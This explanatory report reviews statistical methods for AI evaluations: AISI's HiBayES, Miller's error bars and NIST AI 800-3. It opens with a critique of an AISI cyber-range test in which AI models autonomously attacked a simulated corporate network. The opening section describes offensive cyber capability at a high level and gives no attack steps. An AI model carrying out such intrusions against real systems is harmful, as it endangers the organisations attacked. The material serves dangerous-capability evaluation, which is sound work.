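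Much of the press coverage focused on the fastest of the 12 runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, uses this time, though the article also gives the median of 15.4 hours. The fastest time is a poor summary because it tends to fall as evaluators make more attempts, even if the model stays the same. Some reports also compared the five hours with the five months that AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that this compares the work of building a test with the work of passing it.

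The token budget affected the results here too. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. With a limit of 50 million, fewer than half of the same runs would have succeeded. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

AISI also found that a configuration error in its test network had given the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers intended. The models still had no login details, but they could skip the first stage of the attack, in which an outsider has to take over one of the company's outward-facing machines. AISI says they effectively began from "assumed compromise", the position of an attacker who is already inside.

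No confidence interval reflects such an error, because it was there in every run. Its effect is easier to see if the attack is split into two stages:

$$P(\text{full attack}) = P(\text{gets inside}) \times P(\text{reaches the goal once inside})$$

The test was meant to measure a model's chance of completing the full attack, which is its chance of getting inside multiplied by its chance of finishing once inside. The results mainly concern the second factor, which is probably high for GPT-6.2 Astra. The first could be anything from zero to one, and a model that got inside only half the time would complete the full attack at most half the time. The models may well have been able to get in without the extra access, but that can't be inferred from these runs.

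The error weakens some conclusions more than others. AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk. One criterion for that rating is the ability to devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. The runs are good evidence that the models can devise new attacks, since AISI had not planted an attack route and saw them do original security research, but weaker evidence that they can carry out an attack from end to end.

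The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable, because the mistake gave all three models the same extra access. It could still exaggerate the gap if only the stronger models noticed and used that access. Comparisons with the earlier ranges may even have become fairer, since agents there also started with network access. But AISI can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than "The Last Ones", so it can't add the result to the time horizon trend.

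Other features of the range limit how far the result applies to real companies. The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an attack. AISI turned off one Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked software updates from September 2026 onward. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or ordinary users, which gave an attacker less to search through but also fewer ways in. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better scaffold, a larger budget or human help could improve it. That is a fair description of what the models can do on this network, but a company with an alert security team might be harder to attack than Zero Energy was.

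In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside, which would give an estimate of each stage. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, a dozen runs from each starting point would cost about $4,000 in total for model use, or somewhat more if the agent takes much longer to get inside.

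## HiBayES, the UK institute's hierarchical Bayesian method

A dozen runs on one simulated network leave a wide range of possible success rates, and agent tests can cost too much to run many more. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes AISI's method for learning more from the results it already has by analyzing many tests together, so that results on one coding benchmark can inform the estimate for another.

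The HiBayES paper objects to the common practice of averaging scores and comparing the averages with a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. It argues that this practice ignores how results are grouped and leads to overconfident conclusions. The paper says HiBayES gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. That would make it valuable for testing agents, since a single task can cost hundreds of dollars in tokens.

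### The parts of the model

If a model makes n attempts, each with the same chance p of success, the number of successes s follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(s) = \binom{n}{s}p^s(1-p)^{n-s}$$

Once the data are known, the same formula gives their probability under each possible value of p, which statisticians call the likelihood. Three successes in ten attempts have a probability of about 27 percent if p is 0.3 but only 4 percent if p is 0.6, so 0.3 explains the data better.

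The chance of success may depend on the task, the AI model and the settings, and the simplest way to combine their effects is to add them up. Adding probabilities can give impossible results, such as 110 percent, so HiBayES adds effects on a different scale, the log-odds or logit:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 50 percent has a logit of 0, 80 percent has 1.39 and 99 percent has 4.6. Adding 1 to the logit raises a 50 percent chance to 73 percent but a 90 percent chance only to 96, so no sum of effects can go above 100 percent. The general equation is

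$$\text{logit}(p_i) = \beta_0 + \beta_1X_{1i} + \dots + \beta_kX_{ki}$$

Each X is a feature of attempt i, such as whether the agent had a Python tool, and the matching β is that feature's effect on the log-odds.

The data also have levels. Attempts belong to tasks, tasks to benchmarks, and benchmarks to domains such as coding or reasoning. Several AI models usually attempt the same tasks. A hierarchical model has a separate estimate for each member of a level and connects the estimates through partial pooling.

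### Partial pooling by hand

Suppose an agent solves tasks of one kind 40 percent of the time on average, and then solves a new task of that kind in 5 of 5 attempts. An evaluator who looks only at the new task would estimate a success rate of 100 percent, and one who looks only at the group would estimate 40. Partial pooling gives a figure in between by treating the group average μ as if it were m earlier attempts:

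$$\text{estimate} = \frac{m\mu + s}{m+n}$$

If the group average weighs as much as ten attempts, it contributes 4 successes and 6 failures. Adding the 5 new successes makes 9 successes in 15 attempts, or 60 percent. If the agent had solved the task in 50 of 50 attempts, the estimate would be 54 out of 60, or 90 percent. The group average has less effect on the estimate when there are more data on the task itself.

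The starting assumption is called the prior. In this example it is a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 100 percent. It gives a 95 percent probability that the new task's success rate is between about 14 and 70 percent. In a hierarchical model, evaluators don't choose the 40 percent or the weight of ten by hand. The model estimates both from the data, starting from broader priors. The more similar the success rates of the tasks in a group, the more strongly the model pulls each estimate toward the group's average.

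This pull, known as shrinkage, corrects many extreme results that are due to luck, but it also distorts extreme results that are accurate. If an agent is mediocre at most kinds of attack but always succeeds at one, an estimate of 60 percent after five successes is worse than the raw score. Evaluators looking for a single dangerous skill should check the raw results as well.

### How the software finds the answer

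Bayes' rule combines the prior with the likelihood to give the posterior, the probability of each possible value after seeing the data:

$$\text{posterior} \propto \text{prior} \times \text{likelihood}$$

For one unknown success rate, a computer can calculate the posterior probability for every value from 0 to 100 percent. A statistical model covering a hundred tasks and several AI models has too many combinations of values to try them all. HiBayES therefore uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), in which the program moves step by step through the possible combinations, following rules that make it spend more time where the posterior probability is higher. The combinations it visits form a sample from the posterior. By default, HiBayES runs four chains in parallel. For each chain, it discards 2,000 warm-up steps and keeps the next 2,000 to 4,000.

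Evaluators need to check that the chains have settled on the same answer. R-hat compares variation between chains with variation within them and should be close to 1. The effective sample size is lower than the number of steps when successive steps are very similar. A third check counts divergences, points where the program's path became numerically unreliable. The default limits in AISI's *Checkers* are an R-hat of 1.01, an effective sample size of 1,000 and no divergences. Luettgau and colleagues also plot the chains, which should look like "hairy caterpillars". Passing these checks shows that the program has solved the equations properly, but the equations may still describe the test badly.

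The results usually appear as a 95 percent highest posterior density interval (HPDI), the narrowest range that holds 95 percent of the posterior. If a model succeeds in 10 of 10 attempts and every success rate was assumed equally likely beforehand, the HPDI runs from 76 to 100 percent. An interval that cut 2.5 percent of the posterior from each end would run from 72 to 99.8 percent, which excludes a perfect success rate, the value that fits the data best.

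The posterior is also useful for safety thresholds. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a policy that treats a model as worrying if it gets more than 25 percent of a benchmark right, and ask whether a score of 24.9 percent is harmless if 25.1 percent is risky. If every success rate was considered equally likely beforehand and a model solves 30 of 100 tasks, the probability that its true rate is above 25 percent is about 88 percent. A policy could then require the developer to act once that probability reaches a set level.

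### One model on coding and reasoning

Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate the method on three cases. The AI models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores serve only as illustrations. In the first case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions once each. For domain j, the statistical model is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Correct}_j &\sim \text{Binomial}(n_j, p_j)\\
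\text{logit}(p_j) &= \text{domain}_j\\
\text{domain}_j &\sim \text{Normal}(\bar{\mu}, \sigma_{\text{domain}})\\
\bar{\mu} &= \mu_{\text{overall}} + \sigma_{\text{overall}} \cdot z\\
\mu_{\text{overall}} &\sim \text{Normal}(0,1), \quad z \sim \text{Normal}(0,1)\\
\sigma_{\text{overall}} &\sim \text{HalfNormal}(0.5), \quad \sigma_{\text{domain}} \sim \text{HalfNormal}(0.1)
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol ~ means "follows the distribution". The third line partially pools the domains by drawing both from a bell curve with mean μ̄ and spread σ_domain. A half-normal distribution is the positive half of a bell curve centered on zero, so HalfNormal(0.1) favors small spreads.

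HiBayES estimated success rates of 47 percent for coding (interval 44 to 49) and 84 percent for reasoning (interval 83 to 85). Luettgau and colleagues plotted these intervals beside the conventional ones, which they concluded were much narrower and could mislead.

The difference comes from the plot's error bars. According to the caption, the conventional bars show one standard error of the mean, which covers only about 68 percent of the uncertainty, while the Bayesian bars cover 95 percent. AISI's *HiBayES*, a blog post about the paper, repeats the comparison. With this many questions, ordinary 95 percent intervals are almost exactly the same as the Bayesian ones. The ordinary intervals run from 44.2 to 49.8 percent for coding and from 83.1 to 84.9 percent for reasoning.

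The comparison with the t-test is also unfair. Luettgau and colleagues chose a dependent-samples test, which pairs each result in one group with a result in the other, and then objected that they would have to invent or discard data because the groups differ in size. Coding questions have no natural pairing with reasoning questions, so the usual choice would be an independent-samples test, which works with groups of different sizes and which they use in the second case.

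Luettgau and colleagues make a stronger point about the overall score. Averaging all 8,025 answers gives about 78 percent, because there are five times as many reasoning questions as questions in the other domain. HiBayES gives an overall estimate midway between the two domains. Evaluators could also average the two domain scores, which gives 65.5 percent. Luettgau and colleagues say the standard error of that average would be unreliable, but if the two scores are independent, it is half the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The interval for the average of these two domains is then about 64 to 67 percent.

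The same weighting problem remains within the coding domain, which combines 1,000 questions from DS-1000, a test of data science code, with 257 from MBPP, a set of Python problems. In the second case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solves about 37 percent of DS-1000 and scores 47 percent on coding overall, which implies about 86 percent on MBPP. If the two benchmarks counted equally, its coding score would be about 61 percent.

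### Two models on four benchmarks

The second case compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o. It adds a level for individual benchmarks, which Luettgau and colleagues call subdomains. For AI model i, domain j and benchmark k,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{model}_i &= \mu_{\text{overall}} + \sigma_{\text{model}} \cdot z_i\\
\text{domain}_{i,j} &= \text{model}_i + \sigma_{\text{domain}} \cdot z_{i,j}\\
\text{subdomain}_{i,j,k} &= \text{domain}_{i,j} + \sigma_{\text{subdomain}} \cdot z_{i,j,k}
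\end{aligned}
$$

Each z follows a standard normal distribution, and each spread σ has the HalfNormal(0.1) prior. The last line gives the logit of the success rate.

GPT-4o did better than Claude on two of the benchmarks. On DS-1000, GPT-4o's interval was 47 to 53 percent and Claude's was 34 to 40. On BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes/no questions, GPT-4o's interval was 80 to 83 percent and Claude's was 75 to 78. The t-tests showed the same two differences. Ordinary 95 percent intervals around the same estimates have the same limits after rounding, so here too the HiBayES results agree with the conventional analysis.

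The July 2025 version of the paper says the Bayesian intervals are wider than the conventional ones because of shrinkage. But the conventional bars again show one standard error. Shrinkage in the usual sense also moves estimates toward the group average and typically narrows intervals, since each estimate gains information from the others.

Luettgau and colleagues also say that HiBayES needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Such corrections exist because an evaluator who makes twenty comparisons between equally good models at the 95 percent level should expect about one false alarm. Partial pooling can prevent many of these false alarms by pulling chance differences toward zero, but in this case there are so many questions that pooling barely moves the estimates and gives very little protection.

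The equations also have no term for how hard each benchmark is for both AI models. They place each model's coding score under that model's own average, so if DS-1000 is hard for GPT-4o, that has almost no effect on the estimate of how hard it is for Claude. Adding a shared difficulty term for each benchmark would use the data better.

### Narrow priors and two domains

The HalfNormal(0.1) prior puts 95 percent of its probability on a spread below 0.2 in log-odds, which implies that success rates in different domains usually differ by only a few percentage points. In the first case, the model's prior probability of a gap as large as the one between 47 and 84 percent was about one in a million.

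That did little harm with thousands of questions, because the data overruled the prior. The risk is greater in small tests, which are supposed to be the method's strength. For a fixed spread σ, the weight of the group average in attempts is roughly

$$m \approx \frac{1}{\sigma^2\,p(1-p)}$$

At a success rate of 50 percent, the group average carries as much weight as 4 attempts if the spread is 1, 16 if it is 0.5, and 400 if it is 0.1. Suppose a model solves 10 of 20 coding tasks and 17 of 20 reasoning tasks. With the priors from the first case, the estimated gap would shrink from 35 percentage points to about two. The estimates would look stable mainly because the similarity between domains was built into the priors.

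Two domains are also too few to estimate the spread well, because they provide only one difference. The problem is worse at the top of the first model, where there is only one μ̄, so the data can't separate μ_overall from the term added to it. The width of the interval for μ_overall therefore depends heavily on the prior for σ_overall.

Luettgau and colleagues accept that evaluators have to choose priors and argue for stating these assumptions openly so others can criticize them. They recommend prior predictive checks, in which evaluators simulate results from the priors alone and judge whether they look plausible. In the first case, the simulated coding and reasoning scores would nearly always have been close together. Evaluators can also repeat the analysis with a wider prior and report both results. If the conclusion changes, the data are not strong enough to settle the question.

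None of the three cases tests the claim about small samples directly. AISI could draw 20 questions at random from each benchmark, fit the model, and check how often its intervals contain the score from the full set. Repeating this with ordinary intervals, and with several priors, would show which method works best with little data.

### Tasks that agents always or never solve

The third case is closer to AISI's agent tests. It uses 11,650 observations from the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini attempted the tasks at several levels of reasoning effort, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview attempted them only without reasoning. Luettgau and colleagues describe the design as ten attempts per task and model, but the totals ranged from 789 observations for GPT-4.5-preview to 4,664 for o3-mini.

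The models either always solved or never solved most tasks. A binomial model with the same success rate for every task can't reproduce this pattern. If every task had a 50 percent chance of success, only about one in 500 would have the same result in all ten attempts.

Luettgau and colleagues therefore used a beta-binomial model, which first draws a success rate θ for each combination of AI model, task and effort level, and then draws the successes:

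$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Correct} &\sim \text{Binomial}(n, \theta)\\
\theta &\sim \text{Beta}\big(p\varphi,\ (1-p)\varphi\big)\\
\text{logit}(p) &= \text{model}_i + \text{difficulty}_d + \gamma_{i,d} \cdot \text{effort} + \text{task}_j
\end{aligned}
$$

Here p is the expected success rate, and φ sets how closely the actual rates cluster around it. φ plays the same role as the weight of ten attempts in the example of pooling by hand, where p was 0.4 and φ was 10. When φ is small, most rates are near 0 or 100 percent. If p and φ are both 0.5, all ten attempts at a task will have the same result for about 55 percent of tasks.

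To choose between statistical models, Luettgau and colleagues used the Widely Applicable Information Criterion (WAIC), which estimates how well each one would predict new data. On the log scale it is

$$\text{WAIC} = \sum_i \ln\big(\text{mean}_s\,p(y_i \mid \theta_s)\big) - \sum_i \text{Var}_s\big(\ln p(y_i \mid \theta_s)\big)$$

In this formula, y_i is one result, θ_s is one sample of the model's unknown parameters, and the mean and variance are taken over all the samples. The first term rewards a good fit, and the second penalizes a model for being flexible enough to fit noise. Values closer to zero are better.

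The beta-binomial model had the best WAIC, ahead of a binomial model with the same predictors and a "null" binomial model with no term for reasoning effort. Luettgau and colleagues therefore recommend beta-binomial models for agent tests. They attribute the result to the binomial model's assumption that success rates have a single peak. But their binomial equation also has a term for each task, and normally distributed log-odds can produce two peaks, one near 0 and one near 100 percent, if their standard deviation is above about 1.4. A more likely explanation is that the binomial model makes each task easier or harder by the same amount for every AI model and effort level, whereas the beta-binomial model lets that amount differ for each combination of AI model and effort level.

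The comparison is weaker evidence that reasoning effort matters, because the winning model both includes effort and uses a beta-binomial distribution, while the null model does neither. A fairer test would compare two beta-binomial models, one with effort and one without.

In the estimates, extra effort helped o3-mini at all three difficulty levels and o1 on easy and medium tasks, with a slightly larger gain for o3-mini. For o1 on hard tasks, the interval included zero. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that effort was "not effective" there, but such an interval may also include a useful gain. The statistical model also assumes that each step up in effort adds the same amount to the log-odds, so it can't show whether the benefit levels off. The near-zero effects for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview are uninformative because neither model's effort level varied.

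### Deciding whether two models differ

Luettgau and colleagues propose a rule for comparing two AI models by their highest posterior density intervals (HPDIs). If the intervals don't overlap, the models differ. If they partly overlap, the result is inconclusive. If the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one, the models perform equally well. The researchers consider the ability to reach this last conclusion a major advantage over conventional tests, in which a result that isn't significant doesn't show that two models are equal.

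The rule for equality fails when one interval contains the other only because it is wide. Suppose model A solves 10 of 20 tasks and model B solves 600 of 1,000. A's interval runs from about 30 to 70 percent and B's from 57 to 63. B's interval is inside A's, so the two count as equal under the rule, although the evaluators know very little about A. Fewer attempts widen A's interval and make it more likely that the models will count as equal. A developer could exploit this by testing a new model only a few times and claiming that it is no more dangerous than the old one.

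The rule can also give an inconclusive result when there is good evidence that two models perform equally. If the models solve 600 and 601 of 1,000 tasks, their intervals are almost identical but slightly offset, so neither contains the other.

A better way to compare two models is to calculate the posterior distribution of the difference between their success rates. Evaluators subtract one model's success rate from the other's in each MCMC sample, which gives thousands of plausible differences. If every success rate is assumed equally likely beforehand, there is a 95 percent probability that model B's success rate is between 11 percentage points below and 31 points above model A's, and about an 83 percent probability that it is higher.

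Before claiming that two models are equal, evaluators have to decide how large a difference would matter. If they choose 5 points, there is only about a 24 percent chance that A and B differ by less than that. For the models with 600 and 601 successes, the interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 4 points, which is good evidence that they are practically equal.

The same calculation can detect differences that the overlap rule misses. If two models solve 500 and 555 of 1,000 tasks, their intervals overlap slightly. But the interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 10 percentage points, so the second model is almost certainly better.

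### Miller's error bars

Luettgau and colleagues contrast HiBayES with a simpler method from an Anthropic researcher. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an imaginary, much larger set of similar questions. The score on question i is

$$s_i = x_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where x_i is the model's average score on that question and ε_i is the luck of one attempt. With n independent questions, the standard error of the test score and its 95 percent interval are

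$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(s)}{n}}, \qquad \bar{s} \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}$$

If the model answers each question K times, and the evaluators average those answers, the variance of the test score is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(x) + \text{E}[\sigma_i^2]/K}{n}$$

where σ_i² is the variance of ε_i. More attempts reduce only the second part of the numerator. In Miller's example, in which the success rates on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, two attempts per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. No number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds, but doubling the number of questions halves it. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make answers more consistent, because that changes the behavior under test and can even increase the variation between questions.

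Some questions come in groups, such as several about the same passage. Miller corrects for this by adding a term for how much the scores within each group vary together:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j \ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar{s})(s_{j,c}-\bar{s})$$

The corrected standard error for one Anthropic model was about three times the uncorrected one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It was nearly twice the uncorrected one on MGSM, a set of math questions translated into several languages.

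When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends analyzing the difference on each question. If r is the correlation between their scores, then

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\text{SE}_B}$$

Models usually find the same questions hard, so r is usually positive and the interval gets narrower at no extra cost. With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by half. (Miller's own example says a third, but the formula gives a half.)

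Luettgau and colleagues argue that methods like Miller's need roughly 20 to 30 data points per group, normally distributed data and equal variances. The objection about sample size is sound, because Miller's formula, like the textbook interval for a single task, shows no uncertainty when a model answers every question on a small test correctly. The other two objections don't apply. Individual scores can be zeros and ones as long as there are enough questions for the average score to be roughly normally distributed, and the formula for comparing two models allows each to have its own variance.

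In the worked cases, Miller's method would have used some of the data's structure better than HiBayES did. RACE-H, one of the reasoning benchmarks, has 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages. HiBayES treated the questions as independent, but Miller found that grouping them by passage made the standard error about 10 percent larger. In the second case, both AI models answered the same questions, but neither the t-tests nor the HiBayES equations accounted for this. If the two models' scores on DS-1000 had a correlation of 0.5, a paired comparison would have reduced the standard error of the difference from about 2.2 points to 1.6. A hierarchical model could include terms for passages and individual questions, but evaluators have to add them.

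Miller's method is the better choice for a large question-and-answer test, since it gives nearly the same intervals as HiBayES and requires no priors or MCMC. HiBayES is more useful when a test varies several settings at once, has much more data for some settings than others, or includes groups with too few tasks to analyze separately. NIST later took a related approach with mixed models, which also estimate variation at several levels.

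### The software and its later use

AISI has released HiBayES as a free Python package that reads the logs from Inspect, its evaluation software. According to AISI's *Getting Started*, the package loads the logs, filters and prepares the data, fits and checks one or more statistical models, and produces charts and tables. A single configuration file records the choices made at each of these four stages, so another team can repeat the analysis. AISI warns that the package is still in development and that users should expect bugs. On the package's home page, it advises users to explore their data and propose candidate models before they start.

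HiBayES's built-in models don't fully match the paper's advice. AISI's *Statistical Models* lists binomial models with two or three levels, a regression without levels and a model for ordered ratings, but no beta-binomial model, so users who want one for agent tests must write their own. HiBayES does offer versions with exponential priors for cases where the half-normal ones are "too informative", and one sample configuration fits both kinds for comparison.

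AISI's *Communicators* explains that the charts show only the best-fitting model by default. That could hide an important disagreement. If two models fit about equally well but only one shows an effect of reasoning effort, readers should see both.

AISI has since extended the approach to AI graders. It also took part in the most prominent use of HiBayES on agents, the International Network's joint cyber tests of Models E and F. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) used it to analyze all the tests' changes to temperature, prompts, tools and token limits together. Of several statistical models tried, a beta-binomial one again fitted best. It grouped tasks by benchmark and pooled information across the two AI models. Adding a level for domains made the fit slightly worse.

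The choice of benchmark affected success far more than any setting, including temperature, which hurt only Model E when raised. The teams gave the main effects a Normal(0, 1) prior, which allows large changes in either direction. For interactions, such as a temperature effect that differs between models, they used a narrower Normal(0, 0.5) prior, partly because it helped the chains converge. A narrower prior pulls estimates toward zero, so it is unlikely to have created the difference in how temperature affected the models, but it could have hidden smaller differences.

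These results also show why the log-odds scale is useful. The reasoning prompt lowered Model E's score from 67.5 to 62.0 percent on the easier benchmark and from 10.5 to 9.0 percent on the harder one. These drops of 5.5 and 1.5 percentage points are much closer in log-odds, at 0.24 and 0.17. The teams' model therefore makes a reasonable simplification by using a single prompt effect for both benchmarks.

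Researchers outside AISI have used similar methods with their own software. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which compared novices using AI models with novices using only the internet, fitted one statistical model that treated its five laboratory tasks separately and another that partially pooled them. The researchers used leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates how well a model predicts each result from the others, to choose their hierarchical model for individual participants. The HiBayES package offers both this check and WAIC. Unlike WAIC, cross-validation flags individual results that influence the fit so strongly that the estimate may be unreliable. This is a particular risk in the small tests for which AISI designed HiBayES.

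## NIST AI 800-3 and the two meanings of accuracy

HiBayES and Miller's formulas both put an interval around a score. In February 2026 NIST published a report on what such an interval should contain. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which is also known as NIST AI 800-3, distinguish two quantities that evaluators often report simply as accuracy. (A companion draft, NIST AI 800-2, which the agency opened for comment in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers how to run and report a test.)

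Benchmark accuracy is how well an AI model does on the specific questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. For example, a model might average 70 percent over repeated runs on the same 100 chemistry questions, but 64 percent across all the questions that the same writers could have produced.

Let x_i be the model's chance of answering question i correctly. For a test of n questions,

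$$A_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad A_{\text{generalized}} = \text{E}[x]$$

The second average covers the whole population of questions, most of which nobody has written.

### One estimate, two standard errors

Suppose the model makes K attempts at each question and gets a share x̂_i of them right. The average of those shares, x̄, estimates both quantities. Only the uncertainty differs. If evaluators repeated the test to measure benchmark accuracy, they would keep the questions, so only the luck of each attempt would change. To measure generalized accuracy, they would also draw new questions, which might be easier or harder. The standard errors are

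$$\text{SE}_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nK}}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{generalized}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/K}{n}}$$

The within-question variance σ_w² is the average of x_i(1 − x_i). It is zero if the model always gets the same result on the same question. The between-question variance σ_b² measures how much x_i differs from one question to the next. Miller uses the second formula, while the first includes only the within-question variance, which comes from chance.

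As an example, take a test with an average accuracy of 70 percent, a between-question variance of 0.16 and a within-question variance of 0.05.

| Questions | Attempts at each | Standard error, benchmark accuracy (points) | Standard error, generalized accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Ten attempts per question make the estimate of benchmark accuracy about three times as precise but barely improve the estimate of generalized accuracy. Even with unlimited attempts, the standard error for generalized accuracy would stay at 4 points because the evaluators would still have only 100 questions.

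Evaluators often treat repeated answers to the same question as independent. With ten attempts at each of 100 questions, treating all 1,000 answers this way gives a standard error of 1.4 points, which is twice the correct figure for benchmark accuracy and about a third of the correct figure for generalized accuracy.

In practice, evaluators have to estimate the variances from the results:

$$\widehat{\text{SE}}_{\text{benchmark}}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \frac{\hat{x}_i(1-\hat{x}_i)}{K-1}, \qquad \widehat{\text{SE}}_{\text{generalized}}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (\hat{x}_i-\bar{x})^2$$

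The first formula divides by K − 1, so it needs at least two attempts per question. With one attempt, a wrong answer could mean that the model never solves the question or that it happened to fail that time. The second formula works with a single attempt.

### More attempts or more questions

Benchmark accuracy is enough when only the exact questions in the benchmark matter. For example, CAISI (2026) checked its set-up for the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro by reproducing the developer's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Repeated attempts at the same questions make such a check more sensitive. Claims that a model is good at science concern generalized accuracy, and for those, adding questions is better than repeating the same ones.

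But questions can cost far more than attempts. If a new question costs c_q to write and check, and one attempt costs c_a, the number of attempts per question that gives the most precise generalized accuracy for the money is

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_q}{c_a}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

In the example, if a question costs $300 and an attempt costs $3, the best choice is five or six attempts per question. If both cost the same, one attempt per question is best.

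Repeated attempts are more valuable for comparing two models on the same questions, because some of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5 percent significance level, it is

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,\big(\omega^2 + (\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)/K\big)}{\delta^2}$$

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' within-question variances, and ω² is the variance across questions in the difference between their success rates. If both models have the variances in the example, and their success rates on individual questions have a correlation of 0.8, ω² is 0.064. Detecting a 5-point difference then takes about 515 questions with one attempt each, or about 232 with ten. Making ten attempts per question instead of one would reduce the number of questions needed to estimate a single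 model's generalized accuracy by only about a fifth.

### The generalized linear mixed model

NIST AI 800-3 also recommends a method that can narrow the interval for generalized accuracy without more data. A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. In a simple version, the chance p_ij that AI model j answers question i correctly follows

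$$\text{logit}(p_{ij}) = \theta_j - b_i, \qquad b_i \sim \text{Normal}(0, \tau^2)$$

where θ_j is the AI model's ability and b_i is the question's difficulty. The link function, which connects the chance of success to ability and difficulty, is the logit, as in HiBayES. The second part makes the difficulties random draws from a bell curve with spread τ. As with partial pooling in HiBayES, this pulls extreme difficulty estimates toward the average.

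Generalized accuracy is then the average chance of success over the whole bell curve:

$$A_{\text{generalized},\,j} = \int \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-b)}}\;\phi(b;\,0,\tau^2)\,db$$

where φ is the height of the curve at difficulty b. This average can differ a good deal from the chance of success on a question of average difficulty. If an AI model has a 90 percent chance on such a question and the spread is 2, its generalized accuracy is about 80 percent, because it loses more on the harder questions than it gains on the easier ones.

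The bell-curve assumption is also one reason the interval can be narrower. In a simplified case, evaluators know how difficult each question is, and an AI model solves every question below a certain difficulty and fails every harder one. If it solves 95 of 100 questions, counting the failures gives an accuracy estimate with a standard error of about 2.2 points. If evaluators instead assume that difficulty follows a bell curve, they can use all 100 difficulties to estimate the curve's center and spread, then calculate the share of questions too hard for the model. That lowers the standard error to about 1.6 points, as nearly doubling the number of questions would. But the estimate can be badly wrong if the hardest questions don't follow the curve, for instance because several have faulty answer keys.

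Keller and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where researchers know the true accuracy, and then on real results. They found that GLMMs could estimate generalized accuracy correctly and with less uncertainty than methods without a regression model. NIST's *New Report*, a summary on the agency's website, adds the condition "when well specified", meaning the equations have to suit the data. A simulation can show how a method performs under chosen conditions, but evaluators still have to establish that real questions resemble the simulated ones.

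### Twenty-two models on three benchmarks

The real data came from 22 large language models tested on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). NIST compared three methods on GPQA-Diamond. The first takes a simple average and calculates its standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the results by √n. The second, called "regression-free", uses several attempts per question and the standard error suited to the chosen kind of accuracy. The third is the GLMM.

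All the methods gave similar scores, but their intervals differed. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average's intervals were much wider than the regression-free intervals because they included variation between questions, which should not count toward this measure. In the worked example, the simple average would give a margin of 9 points either way, but the correct margin with ten attempts is 1.4. For generalized accuracy, the simple average's intervals were valid but the widest, the regression-free intervals were narrower, and the GLMM's were the narrowest.

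NIST notes that two AI models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One may reliably beat the other on the benchmark's questions without being better at science questions in general.

The GLMM also estimated how difficult each GPQA-Diamond question was for the AI models. Chemistry questions tended to be harder than physics or biology questions. Questions that their writers had labeled "hard undergraduate", "hard graduate" and "expert" had almost the same median difficulty, and difficulty varied most among the undergraduate questions.

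NIST suggests that people and AI models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. The way the test's creators chose the questions could also explain the result. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GPQA-Diamond keeps only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This removes the easiest undergraduate questions and the most obscure expert ones, which would make the labeled groups more alike in difficulty. An expert should check any question that nearly every AI model fails, because it may be hard or its answer key may be wrong.

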